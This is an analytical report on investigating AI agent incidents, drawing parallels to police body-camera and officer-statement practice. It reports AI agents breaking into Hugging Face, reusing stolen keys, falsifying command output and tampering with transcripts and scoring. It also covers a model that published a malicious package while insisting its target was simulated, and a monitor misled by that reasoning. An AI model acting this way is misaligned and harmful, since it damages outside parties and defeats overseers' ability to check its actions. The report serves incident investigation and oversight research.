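Even if these duties had been in force, they would probably not have covered the break-ins of 2026. Hacking tests are not on the high-risk list, and the Act exempts much research before release. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document and report serious incidents, but the Act sets no minimum period for keeping their agents' logs. The EU's voluntary code asks these developers to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. That does not help if a company deletes the log before it notices the incident. Keeping logs for six months would also have been too short for Anthropic's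 January break-in.

### Keeping the model and its surroundings

A log records one run of a model, but an investigator may also need the exact version of the model that acted. Resampling is impossible without it, because a newer version may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the incident.

OpenAI's handling of its research model shows that preserving a model is harder than it sounds. On 29 July, days after it had supposedly shut down the whole family of models, the company found and shut down another saved version that was little used but still running. It also encrypted the main model, which should protect the evidence from theft, but an investigator still needs a secure place to run it. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators access on the company's premises or through a specially built connection.

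The surroundings matter nearly as much. To repeat the attack under its original conditions, an investigator would need the scaffolding, the test, the software store with its flaws and servers that behaved like Hugging Face's did in July. For safety, OpenAI had to wipe compromised machines and rebuild whole systems, and Hugging Face had to fix the vulnerabilities in its own. Copying each machine before repairing it would let an investigator recreate those conditions later on a closed network.

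OpenAI did make at least one such copy. It preserved the software store's storage on 5 July, before the replacement that erased the agents' earlier messages, so the copy may still contain those messages. Some of them evidently survive somewhere, because OpenAI's report quotes one from 12 May in which an agent asks others to upload a missing file. A future investigator should ask for the 5 July copy first.

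### Storage, privacy and secrets

Storing the text is cheap. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word and takes up about four bytes. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, the whole set would take up about 26 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. The roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would need about 96 terabytes if they averaged 50,000 tokens. That is a modest amount for a company that trains AI models, although reading it all costs far more than storing it.

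A saved model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, about 77 times as much as METR's transcripts. A developer that saves many versions during training may reasonably delete most of them, but it should keep every version that has had access to the internet or to company systems.

The serious objections to keeping logs are about privacy. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and bank account leaves a detailed record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more human activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. Police body cameras raise a similar problem because they film people in their homes, but an agent may work for someone all day, so its log could reveal more.

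A narrower worry is that logs could expose trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from an unreleased model's reasoning, which is why OpenAI limited the passages that METR could quote. This risk is a good reason to keep logs out of public view, but not to delete them.

The security problem is more immediate, because records of an attack can contain the means to repeat it. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the software store: an encrypted signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging an administrator's pass. A company that stores evidence where its agents can read it may be helping them carry out the next attack. Hugging Face was more careful in its own investigation. It analysed the attack on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

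Investigators need different levels of access. Chan and colleagues suggest varying both the detail and the number of records that each person can obtain. A researcher studying trends might get only statistics, while a regulator might search logs from which the company has removed names. An incident investigator might get identifiable records of particular runs after convincing an independent adjudicator that the records are necessary. Someone should log these searches too, because officials can misuse their access, for example by looking up a neighbour's agent.

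Fixed retention periods limit the damage further. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that a company extends when an investigation requires it, and longer storage for agents that can do more harm. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. A workable rule might be to keep logs of ordinary conversations for 30 days, logs of agents that can run code or spend money for a year, and anything connected with a suspected incident until the inquiry ends. The one-year period is a judgement, but it would have covered the seven months that Anthropic needed.

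A company can delete the text of an entry without breaking a tamper-evident log if the software hashes each entry's text and builds the chain from those hashes. The company deletes the text but keeps its hash. An investigator can still verify the rest of the chain and see that the entry existed, but can't read it.

The hardest cases involve customers who want no record at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers agreements under which they store nothing by default. A developer can still monitor these customers' agents in real time without storing anything, but if the monitor misses something, the developer will have no transcript to examine. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to ask for these terms. A developer could offer the terms for reading and drafting but require a log, perhaps kept by the customer, before an agent can run code on outside systems. If the customer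 kept the log, an investigator would have to obtain it from someone who might be to blame for the incident.

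## Whether the actor's own account can be trusted

After a shooting, the officer who fired usually knows more than anyone else about why it happened. The officer also has the strongest reason to distort the answer, and even an honest officer may misremember a violent event. Police departments therefore have rules about when to question officers, what officers may review beforehand and who may use the answers. Investigators who question an AI model face some of the same problems, and a few that police do not.

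### Compelled statements and waiting periods

A supervisor at the scene first asks questions about public safety, such as which way the officer fired, who is hurt and where a suspect went. Full interviews come later. The Police Executive Research Forum advises departments not to describe the answers given at the scene as "compelled", because that word could bring them under the *Garrity* rule, which keeps compelled statements out of criminal trials.

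In *Garrity*, officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets were told that they could stay silent but would lose their jobs if they did. The resulting rule makes early compelled interviews risky for prosecutors, who must then show that their evidence came from sources wholly independent of the compelled statement. Philadelphia nevertheless requires a statement within 72 hours and Portland, Oregon, within 48, and both then separate internal affairs from the criminal investigators. The Police Executive Research Forum warns that this separation can fail if someone overhears a conversation, or if information passes from one side up to the chief and then down to the other.

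Under the rule, prosecutors cannot use what the officer says, which removes one reason to lie. But the department can still dismiss the officer for breaking its policies, so a compelled statement is not necessarily frank.

In a survey by the Police Executive Research Forum, 31% of departments did not try to interview an officer until a fixed period had passed, usually 48 hours. Supporters of the delay say that one or two nights' sleep helps a traumatised officer remember. Pezdek (2023), in *Principles for Developing a Body-Worn Camera Policy for Police Officers*, calls this a myth. Pezdek, a cognitive scientist who advised the San Francisco police, recommends a thorough interview within 24 hours. David Zibolski, the police chief in Fargo, North Dakota, points out that an officer who waits two days will see news reports and social media posts about the shooting. The forum concludes that any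 waiting period should be a maximum, which still allows some delay for an officer who is too shaken to talk.

### Whether officers should watch the footage first

The most heated dispute is over whether officers should see their body-camera footage before they write a report. Police unions want them to, and for routine reports the unions have largely won. According to Farber (2024), nine of the ten largest American police departments allow it. New Jersey banned the practice in 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, and lifted the ban for most incidents less than two years later.

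Departments increasingly make an exception for shootings. San Jose tells officers to watch the footage, including other officers' footage, before writing most reports, but after a shooting it interviews them before they watch any. Farber thinks such exceptions show that departments see the value of a memory unaffected by footage when they may end up opposing their own officer in a legal case. Farber argues that they should see the same value when the officer's opponent is a member of the public.

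In 2014 the Police Executive Research Forum recommended letting officers watch video of a critical incident before giving a statement. It now recommends first taking a statement of what the officer saw, heard and felt, then showing the officer the video and letting them add to the statement. In its 2023 survey, 56% of agencies let officers watch the video first, compared with 92% in a 2019 analysis. The two figures come from different groups of agencies, so the actual decline may be smaller or larger.

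The argument for interviewing officers before they watch the video rests partly on *Graham v. Connor* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight. A body camera does not record that viewpoint. Pezdek compares an officer who has watched the video to a fingerprint examiner who already knows that the suspect's DNA was at the scene. In both cases, one piece of evidence has influenced the other, so the investigator cannot treat them as independent.

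Officers worry that an honest mistake will look like a lie. Pezdek replies that nobody should expect a memory to match a video exactly, and that a perfect match should arouse suspicion. Seattle's police contract forbids discipline over such a discrepancy unless the city proves the officer intended to deceive. In Denver, officers may watch the video first, but the department says only one had chosen to in eight years.

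### What watching does to a statement

Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, ran an experiment to separate the benefits of watching one's own footage from the costs. They had 97 students wear virtual reality headsets and chest cameras while witnessing a theft in a bar. The students could turn and look wherever they liked. A week later, half of them wrote a statement and half did not. Half of each group then watched their own footage, while the others watched a nature documentary. Finally, everyone wrote a statement or revised the one they had.

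| | Correct details in final statement | Share of details correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote first, then watched footage | 42 | 98% |
| Watched footage, then wrote | 47 | 97% |
| Wrote first, no footage | 29 | 89% |
| No footage, then wrote | 29 | 91% |

Watching the footage clearly helped, and the order made no significant difference to these totals. But watching also shifted the students' statements towards what the camera had recorded. On average, the students' heads had pointed 38 degrees away from their chests, so they had seen things the camera missed. These off-camera details made up 8% of the correct details from students who did not watch the footage and 4% from those who did.

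Part of that difference arises simply because the footage gave the watchers many more on-camera details to report. The revisions are better evidence of a real loss. Students who wrote first and then watched added about 10.5 correct details on average and removed 0.7 wrong ones, but they also removed 2.3 correct ones. Adams and colleagues found that the camera had missed the correct details that students removed. The number of correct details removed varied widely among students, so a few of them may account for much of the loss.

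Writing first did not stop the students from later cutting true details, but it preserved those details in the first draft. A department that lets officers revise a statement and then discards the original loses most of the benefit of asking early.

The students faced no danger and had no career to protect. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo came closer to real police work in a field experiment with about 100 Dutch officers, who arrested a somewhat aggressive suspect in a training exercise. The officers' reports were significantly more accurate and complete after they watched the footage and revised them. The researchers recommend that officers keep the first version, mark every change, and note the time in the footage that prompted it. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* calls a similar two-step procedure "clean reporting".

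No procedure of this kind catches an officer who decides to lie. But an officer who writes an account before watching the footage will find it harder to make the lie fit, because he or she cannot be sure what the camera recorded.

### The reports on Laquan McDonald

In October 2014, Chicago police officer Jason Van Dyke shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald sixteen times. Van Dyke reported that McDonald had come towards him swinging a knife, and other officers at the scene supported this in their reports. Video from a police dashboard camera shows McDonald holding a knife but walking on a path away from the officers when Van Dyke opens fire. Van Dyke keeps firing after McDonald falls.

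The city released the video 13 months later, and in 2018 a jury convicted Van Dyke of second-degree murder. Prosecutors charged three other officers with conspiring to cover up what had happened. A judge acquitted them in 2019, reasoning in part that people watching from different positions can describe the same event differently. But that year the city's police board dismissed four more members of the department over their accounts of the shooting.

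The video disproved the central claim about McDonald's movements, but it could not show whether each officer who repeated the claim knew it was false. The judge and the police board, who considered different officers, reached different conclusions on that question. Several matching reports would normally strengthen a case, but these added very little because the officers worked together and had good reason to support a colleague.

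The detective's report may be the most troubling document, because he had access to the dashboard video and described it as consistent with the witnesses' accounts. Having a recording doesn't correct a false account if the person reviewing it already believes that account.

### What a model writes and what it answers

Investigators can draw on two kinds of testimony from an AI agent. The first is the chain of thought, which is written during the run and so resembles a statement that an officer makes before watching any video. Investigators can obtain the second kind later by cutting the transcript at a chosen point, inserting a question from a human and collecting the model's answers, often many times.

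Neither gives a direct view of what caused an action. A language model produces each piece of text by running a calculation over all of its input, including its instructions, the results of its commands and its earlier reasoning. The chain of thought is a product of that calculation and then becomes part of the input to the next step, so it can influence what the model does. But it may also contain an acceptable-sounding reason for something the model would have done anyway.

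An answer to a later question is less direct evidence of why the model acted. The copy that answers has no memory of the run apart from the transcript, which includes its own earlier justifications, so it is like an officer who has just watched the video and reread the report. The wording of the question also affects the answer. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often produced a different account from a direct question about the real internet.

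Anthropic says it still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most in practice, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience justifies some comfort with the evidence but is not a very strong reason to believe it. The company's work on Claude Mythos 5 shows how an investigator can test such accounts instead of simply accepting or rejecting them.

### What Mythos 5 said about its surroundings

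Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company's systems. It read in a document that one of the company's users regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Mythos 5 decided to register the name and publish a malicious version of the package. It took hundreds of actions trying to get an email address and a phone number for the registration, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for them. Throughout, it mostly described the internet as a simulation. When it found many real websites, it took them as a sign of how elaborate the simulation was.

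Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognise the evidence. It showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three of its actions, about 1%. It treated the results as simulated in 72% and did not address the question in the other 27%.

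The contrast is striking, but it somewhat overstates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the incident raised the matter only when it chose to. The copies also lacked the instructions, which said there was no internet access and so gave some reason to suspect that a realistic website was a prop. The test shows that Mythos 5 could recognize the signs when it saw them without the rest of the transcript. It failed to do so in the incident because of something in that context, and the instructions were only part of the cause.

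The timing of its answers supports the same conclusion. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, about 88% of its answers were yes. By action 250 the figure had fallen to around 15%, although evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating. It was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

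The answers also rose from near zero to about 40% after the second compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary so that the model can continue. A belief that changes this much when the software summarizes the history is a poor guide to what the model had concluded from the evidence.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when it was told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read, in 27% of answers compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic suspects that the model holds back such concerns when communicating with people, but does not consider the effect large. The assurance works a little like the *Garrity* rule, which also limits who can use an answer. But the private answers are not necessarily the true ones, because the word "private" may itself suggest to a model that it has something to confess.

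The model contradicted itself when pressed. Where it admitted a small chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, the model first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that number a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. Nothing about the target had changed between the two answers, so they can't both be honest estimates.

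Contradictions do not always reveal dishonesty. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the system of the real company it had attacked, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not. Because the second question strongly suggested its answer, the concession shows that Opus 4.7 could work out the right conclusion, but not that it had known this during the attack.

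### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

Resampling relies on the model's behavior rather than its testimony. In one experiment, Anthropic went back to action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed itself to the malicious package. The researchers edited the preceding result, or added a new one, to make the environment look more clearly real or more clearly fake. For instance, details of a genuine security certificate suggested that the site was real. They then let the model continue for five turns, with another Claude model simulating the responses to its commands, and repeated this many times.

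If Mythos 5 had acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious. With stronger evidence that the target was real, the share of runs in which its reasoning included that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting against outside systems stayed near 45%. In one run it wrote that the site looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

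The researchers also asked the rerun copies whether their actions might affect real people or systems. Across this experiment and a similar one at action 58, only 17% of the copies acknowledged a possible effect after seeing evidence that the target was real, compared with 10% normally, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. So a model could write that its target might be real and then deny that it was putting anyone at risk.

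Unambiguous evidence did change its behaviour. When the results included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Together the results suggest that the model would stop if it was certain of doing harm but treated anything less than certainty as permission. Most people would call that recklessness in a person. The explicit statement may also have worked partly as an instruction, since it was practically a notice that the host was outside the exercise.

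In another set of reruns, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. The model seems to have continued partly because it had already started, and an investigator who relied on its stated reasons would probably have missed this.

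Resampling can also support a model's account. In Opus 4.7's account, the target was real but the model had permission. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference to the model's behaviour, and it still engaged with the company's site in about two thirds of the reruns. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read the site. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. These results are what one would expect if a belief about permission was guiding the model.

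The text in the unreleased research model's chain of thought can evidently determine what the model does next. In reruns, the model stopped its attack within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time, and when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated, it never stopped. But the researchers wrote those statements, so the experiment does not prove that the model's own words caused the original attack.

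All these reruns start partway through a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, and some of the later misconduct may simply continue the earlier pattern. The invented responses may also be unconvincing. AI graders did most of the scoring, and Anthropic could not check all of their decisions by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should distort both conditions similarly. The rise from 11% to 88% is therefore more dependable than either number alone.

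### Reviewers who accept the actor's story

A persuasive account can mislead the reviewer as well as the investigator who asked for it. Anthropic had one of its AI monitors, designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, review the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the human messages, the commands and their results, it flagged about 50%. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation had led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed.

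People are open to the same influence. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, tested whether false information from an officer would affect how people remembered body-camera footage. *Discover* magazine reports that a falsified police report misled the volunteers even though the video did not support it. Volunteers who identified more with the police relied more on the report. The detective's conclusion in the McDonald case could have come from this sort of influence or from a wish to protect a colleague, and his report alone does not show which.

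Prosecutors also start from the officer's account. The Cato Institute's *Learning About Police Bias* points out that prosecutors may take police reports at face value and that repeatedly reading biased reports may distort their beliefs.

Hiding the account from every reviewer would be a mistake, however. In the case of the research model, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the model wrote that it had done harm, and the commands and results alone did not trigger one. It would be sensible to have one reviewer read the actions without the reasoning and another read everything, then examine the cases where they disagree. Police departments could do something similar by having an investigator record what the video shows before opening the officer's report. This method doubles the reviewing time, which is a much greater burden for a police department than for a company using AI monitors.

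### Looking inside the model

A model's words may not match what is driving its behavior, so Anthropic also examined its internal activity. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, translates the numbers inside the model into a written description. Another measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word.

Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, or 19%, the first tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. Where the model called its environment simulated, it expressed no doubt in writing, but the second tool found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" 11.6% of the time, against 8.2% in comparable text.

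These findings are weak evidence that the model was less sure than it claimed, because the first tool can produce false descriptions. The tool also described some answers as "building a justification for continuing". That could indicate hidden rationalisation, or it could just summarise an answer in which the model openly argued that it should continue. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive by themselves. A stronger test would use the tools on runs where the model is in a simulation and has good reason to think so. If descriptions of a real environment appeared about 19% of the time there too, the original finding would be very little evidence that the model doubted its own claim.

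### Simulated repeats and the search for a cause

A single incident cannot show whether a model is prone to harmful actions or took one by chance. Anthropic therefore built a simulated version of the task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and ran several models through it from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

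The two newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5, but the series does not show steady progress. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, scored 21% and 22% on the same test, so Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model in the middle of the series. The ranking also depends on the test. In coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its test environment, the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to do so in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

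The absolute rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the AI system running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. A more serious problem is that in every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. It might behave better when the companies are real, but researchers can't ethically let it attack real companies to find out, so this uncertainty will be hard to remove.

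Anthropic then looked for a cause in the model's training and found no single one. Classifiers found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The rate should have risen if training had rewarded the habit directly. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct by reasoning that a website was only simulated. This was more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models. The websites in training really were simulated, so the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

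That explanation is plausible but unproven. The classifiers could count only what the model wrote down, and a habit can also spread from training on quite different tasks. The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers started from the same half-trained model as Mythos 5 and trained a version with a wider range of exercises that rewarded it for respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, this version's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8, against 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. More of this training would probably have reduced the problem, but the result does not explain how the problem arose.

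### Which claims the evidence can support

Much of the disagreement over an actor's account comes from using one kind of evidence to answer a question that needs another.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it cannot settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's statement before watching footage | What the officer remembers perceiving | Whether the memory is accurate or honest |
| Officer's statement after watching footage | A fuller account of events on camera | What the officer perceived at the time |
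| Model's chain of thought | Which warnings and reasons it put into words, and when | Whether those reasons caused the action |
| Model's answers to later questions | What it can recognise when asked, and whether its answers are consistent | What it believed during the run |
| Reruns with altered evidence | Which changes affect its behaviour from that point on | Why the original run went as it did |
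| Simulated repeats | How models compare on the same test | How often they would misbehave in real use |
| Readings of internal activity | A reason to investigate further, if other evidence agrees | Whether the model knowingly deceived anyone |
| Training experiments | Whether a change in training reduces a behaviour | What caused a particular incident |

For Mythos 5, the chain of thought is enough to show that the model noticed signs of a real internet and argued them away. The reruns support the further claim that it was reckless, since greater doubt about the simulation did not make it more careful. No published evidence is good enough to show that it knew the truth and lied about it, and Anthropic reports finding no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Anthropic's first public explanation mistakenly treated what the model said it believed as the reason for what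 it did. An investigator who called the same statements deliberate lies would also be going beyond the evidence.

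## Who can read the record once it exists

Nobody can test an actor's account against the record without reading it, and reading it is usually harder than storing it. The roughly 1,300 transcripts in METR's inquiry at OpenAI would probably fit on a memory stick, but three people could not have read them all in six days, or even in six years. Police departments have had a milder version of this problem since they bought body cameras.

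### How much police footage anyone watches

In the Washington trial, each officer with a camera uploaded about 665 videos a year, so the 1,189 officers in that group would have produced about 790,000 videos annually. If we assume the average video lasted ten minutes, watching them all once would take 132,000 hours, or a year's work for 66 people at 2,000 hours each.

Supervisors therefore watch a sample. Under New York's rule, a sergeant would review five random videos a month, or 60 a year. Eight officers who filmed as much as Washington's did would produce about 5,300 videos a year, so their sergeant would see 1.1% of them. This estimate combines figures from two cities with an assumed squad size, but the share would be small for any plausible squad size. If an officer mistreated people in ten videos a year, a supervisor would have about an 11% chance of seeing at least one of them. Random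 review can reveal a common fault, such as switching the camera on late, but it will usually miss a single assault.

Reviewing footage is manageable when investigators only have to watch the videos relevant to a complaint. New York's civilian board collected 7,530 pieces of footage in 2024. If each ran ten minutes, watching them all once would take about 1,250 hours, less than a year of full-time work for one person. The actual work takes much longer because investigators replay footage and compare several cameras. Caseloads also limit what they can watch. Some investigators at Chicago's former review authority had 60 cases, which leaves 40 minutes per case in a 40-hour week.

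Most people who experience excessive force never complain, so relying on complaints to choose which footage to review leaves much of it unwatched. People investigating AI systems may get even less guidance from complaints, because the victims of an attack may not notice it.

Companies sell software that transcribes body-camera audio and picks out encounters for a supervisor to watch. A vendor's count of the problems its software flagged doesn't show how many it missed. A department could test the software by giving supervisors a mix of flagged and randomly chosen videos without telling them which were which. If they found far more misconduct per hour in the flagged videos, the software would be saving them time. Any misconduct they found in the random videos that the software had not flagged would give a rough idea of how much it missed.

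### The arithmetic for 1,300 transcripts

METR reports that most of the OpenAI transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, but OpenAI redacted some of the figures. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, the whole set would contain 6.5 billion tokens, or about 4.9 billion words at three quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 325,000 hours to read them all, or roughly 160 years of full-time work. If the average was one million tokens, it would still take more than 30 years.

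Even if the three investigators had each read for twelve hours a day for their six days at OpenAI, together they would have covered about 3.2 million words, less than one transcript of the assumed length.

An AI model reads much faster than a person. On the first visit, OpenAI's usage limit let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, and by the third visit the limit was 400 million. At the higher limit, one pass through 6.5 billion tokens could take as little as 16 minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing for all their analysis. Paying people $100,000 a year to read everything once would cost about $16 million, again based on the assumed length.

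### How METR and Redwood divided the work

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of other agents. They ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a human. The model worked through each transcript in chunks small enough to process at once. For each chunk, it listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up the surrounding text and wrote a report. People read the reports and inspected some of the cited passages.

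This shifted the bottleneck to reading the agents' analysis. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which at 500 words a page would take one person more than 30 hours to read. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches, including the one on how agents evaded security checks. According to METR, the reports were also hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings.

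Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified the output of commands, which the investigators discovered only in follow-up work. A later search for such falsification found 96 transcripts but missed the one from the agent that had started the message board.

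The wording of a search could matter as much as its accuracy, so its results are hard to interpret without the definition used. Under a narrow definition, about 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of interfering with the scoring.

The finding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scoring depends partly on analysis that nobody checked closely. METR's analysis agents classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and judged that about 60 mainly wanted information about the scoring and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR says it did not have time to inspect these classifications in detail and that the two motives were often hard to separate. Moving 16 agents from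 the first group to the second would reverse the ranking. METR also read many messages and passages of reasoning directly, so the conclusion is probably right, but the 60% figure is unreliable.

AI agents made the inquiry possible but also made its findings less certain. METR says a similar inquiry would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI, though it thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Semafor treated the inquiry as a real-world test of the hope that people will have enough AI of their own to counter a rogue one, and its verdict that the idea "came up short" is too harsh on AI-assisted reading.

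### A reader that took part in the attack

GPT-5.6 Sol had a conflict of interest in reviewing the transcripts, because copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Using it was rather like asking an officer who had been at a shooting to summarise everyone's statements. Unlike the officer, the reviewing copies had no memory of the attack and no job to lose, but they had the same training as the copies that took part and might rate the same excuses as reasonable.

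METR saw signs of this. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a label that made it look like a routine test. The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent, running the same model, to review the write-up, it made the problem worse by suggesting that the write-up might have been too severe, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

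METR did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed. It also worried that reading about agents that had worked together against the rules might make the model more inclined to do the same. METR suspects the summaries may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were, so any bias may not always have favoured them.

Using OpenAI's model had practical advantages. OpenAI supplied it free and switched off safety filters that had been interfering with the analysis of hacking. Using another company's model would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. It would be better to run a model with downloadable weights on the investigators' own machine inside OpenAI's offices. That model might be less capable, but it could at least recheck the most important passages.

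### Checks that people can do

People should read a random sample of the passages that the AI did not flag, because reading only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not missed cases. For example, the search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results. Inspecting them showed that only three to six were real cases, but could not show how many others the search had missed.

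The sample also has to be random. In one check of the material agents had left in OpenAI's software store, METR relied on a sample selected by GPT-5.6 Sol. A short program that picks entries at random would have been safer, because a model may pick entries that are easy to understand more often than others.

Finding no errors in 100 randomly checked claims still allows an error rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence, by the same 3/*n* rule used for untraced messages. At that rate, the chance of drawing 100 correct claims is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. In an analysis with 10,000 claims, a 3% error rate would mean 300 mistakes. The calculation assumes that the checker would recognise an error and that errors occur independently. If one confused analysis agent wrote 50 of the 100 claims, the sample provides much less information than 100 independent claims would.

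Samples are especially likely to miss rare events, so investigators have to search the whole set to find them. If six of the 1,300 agents had considered warning a human, reading 100 random transcripts in full would give only a 38% chance of finding any of the six.

If two models review the same records, each misses 10% of serious incidents, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of those incidents will get past both. If the same kind of transcript fools both models, the figure could stay close to 10%. Investigators should therefore use models from different developers and give them different evidence. Anthropic found that the monitors misled by Mythos 5's reasoning in one of its three main incidents would still have caught the other two. It also found that the filters that block hacking requests to another of its models, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped all three. People should examine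 the cases where the reviewers disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

Planted break-ins could test Anthropic's searches, and planted falsified commands could show whether METR's search would have caught the subtle falsifications it could not rule out. Someone outside the reading team would insert examples, from crude to very carefully made, into copies of the transcripts and count how many the AI found. If the search found 18 of 20, its estimated detection rate for such examples would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. The result would apply only to the kinds of falsification the tester thought of.

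Every factual claim in an AI's analysis should cite the supporting transcript and action by number, so that a person can look them up. METR checked its estimated times in a similar way, by choosing 20 actions and asking OpenAI for the true times. The times METR had taken directly from transcripts were accurate to within seconds, and its estimates for actions in between were accurate to within minutes.

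The person tracing a claim needs to read what comes before and after it, since METR found that messages and snippets of reasoning made little sense on their own. At half an hour each, 100 claims would take 50 hours to trace, so investigators could trace every claim that supports a main conclusion and a random sample of the rest.

### What an outside body would need

Two documented engagements give very different amounts of time for each run.

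| | OpenAI inquiry | Anthropic inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Time agreed or spent | Six days over three visits | Eight weeks, with a possible extension |
| Agent runs in the incidents | About 1,300 | Seven |
| Staff time per run (estimate) | About 7 minutes | About 137 hours |

The last row assumes three people working eight-hour days in both cases, five days a week at Anthropic. It overstates the reading time at Anthropic, because METR may also interview staff and examine transcripts from outside the incidents. Even so, people could read large parts of all seven runs themselves and use AI mainly to check their work. With eight weeks, the same three people would have had only 44 minutes for each OpenAI transcript.

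More time also lets investigators follow up on what they find. METR received the full contents of the message board late on the last day of its first visit. Near the end of the inquiry, it learned that other agents had persuaded one agent to end its own run early as an experiment on the scoring system, but it had no time to find out what happened. It added another episode after leaving OpenAI's offices and could not confirm whether the agent in that episode had carried out its plan. An investigator should keep access to the evidence until the report is finished.

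The staff need several kinds of skill. Anthropic says that evaluators must understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to accept what it is trained to do. An inquiry into a break-in also needs a security engineer, a statistician to design the samples, a programmer to build search tools and an experienced interviewer. One person may have two or three of these skills. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The six employees in that article have company equipment and workspace for continuing risk assessments, which are separate from the incident inquiry.

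For an incident as large as OpenAI's, tracing 300 claims might take 150 hours, and having people review the 50 most important transcripts might take 800 hours, at two working days each. That is about eight weeks of work for three people, before any interviews, experiments or writing. A team of six could plausibly do the whole job in that time. These workloads are guesses, and a pilot on a few dozen transcripts would test them.

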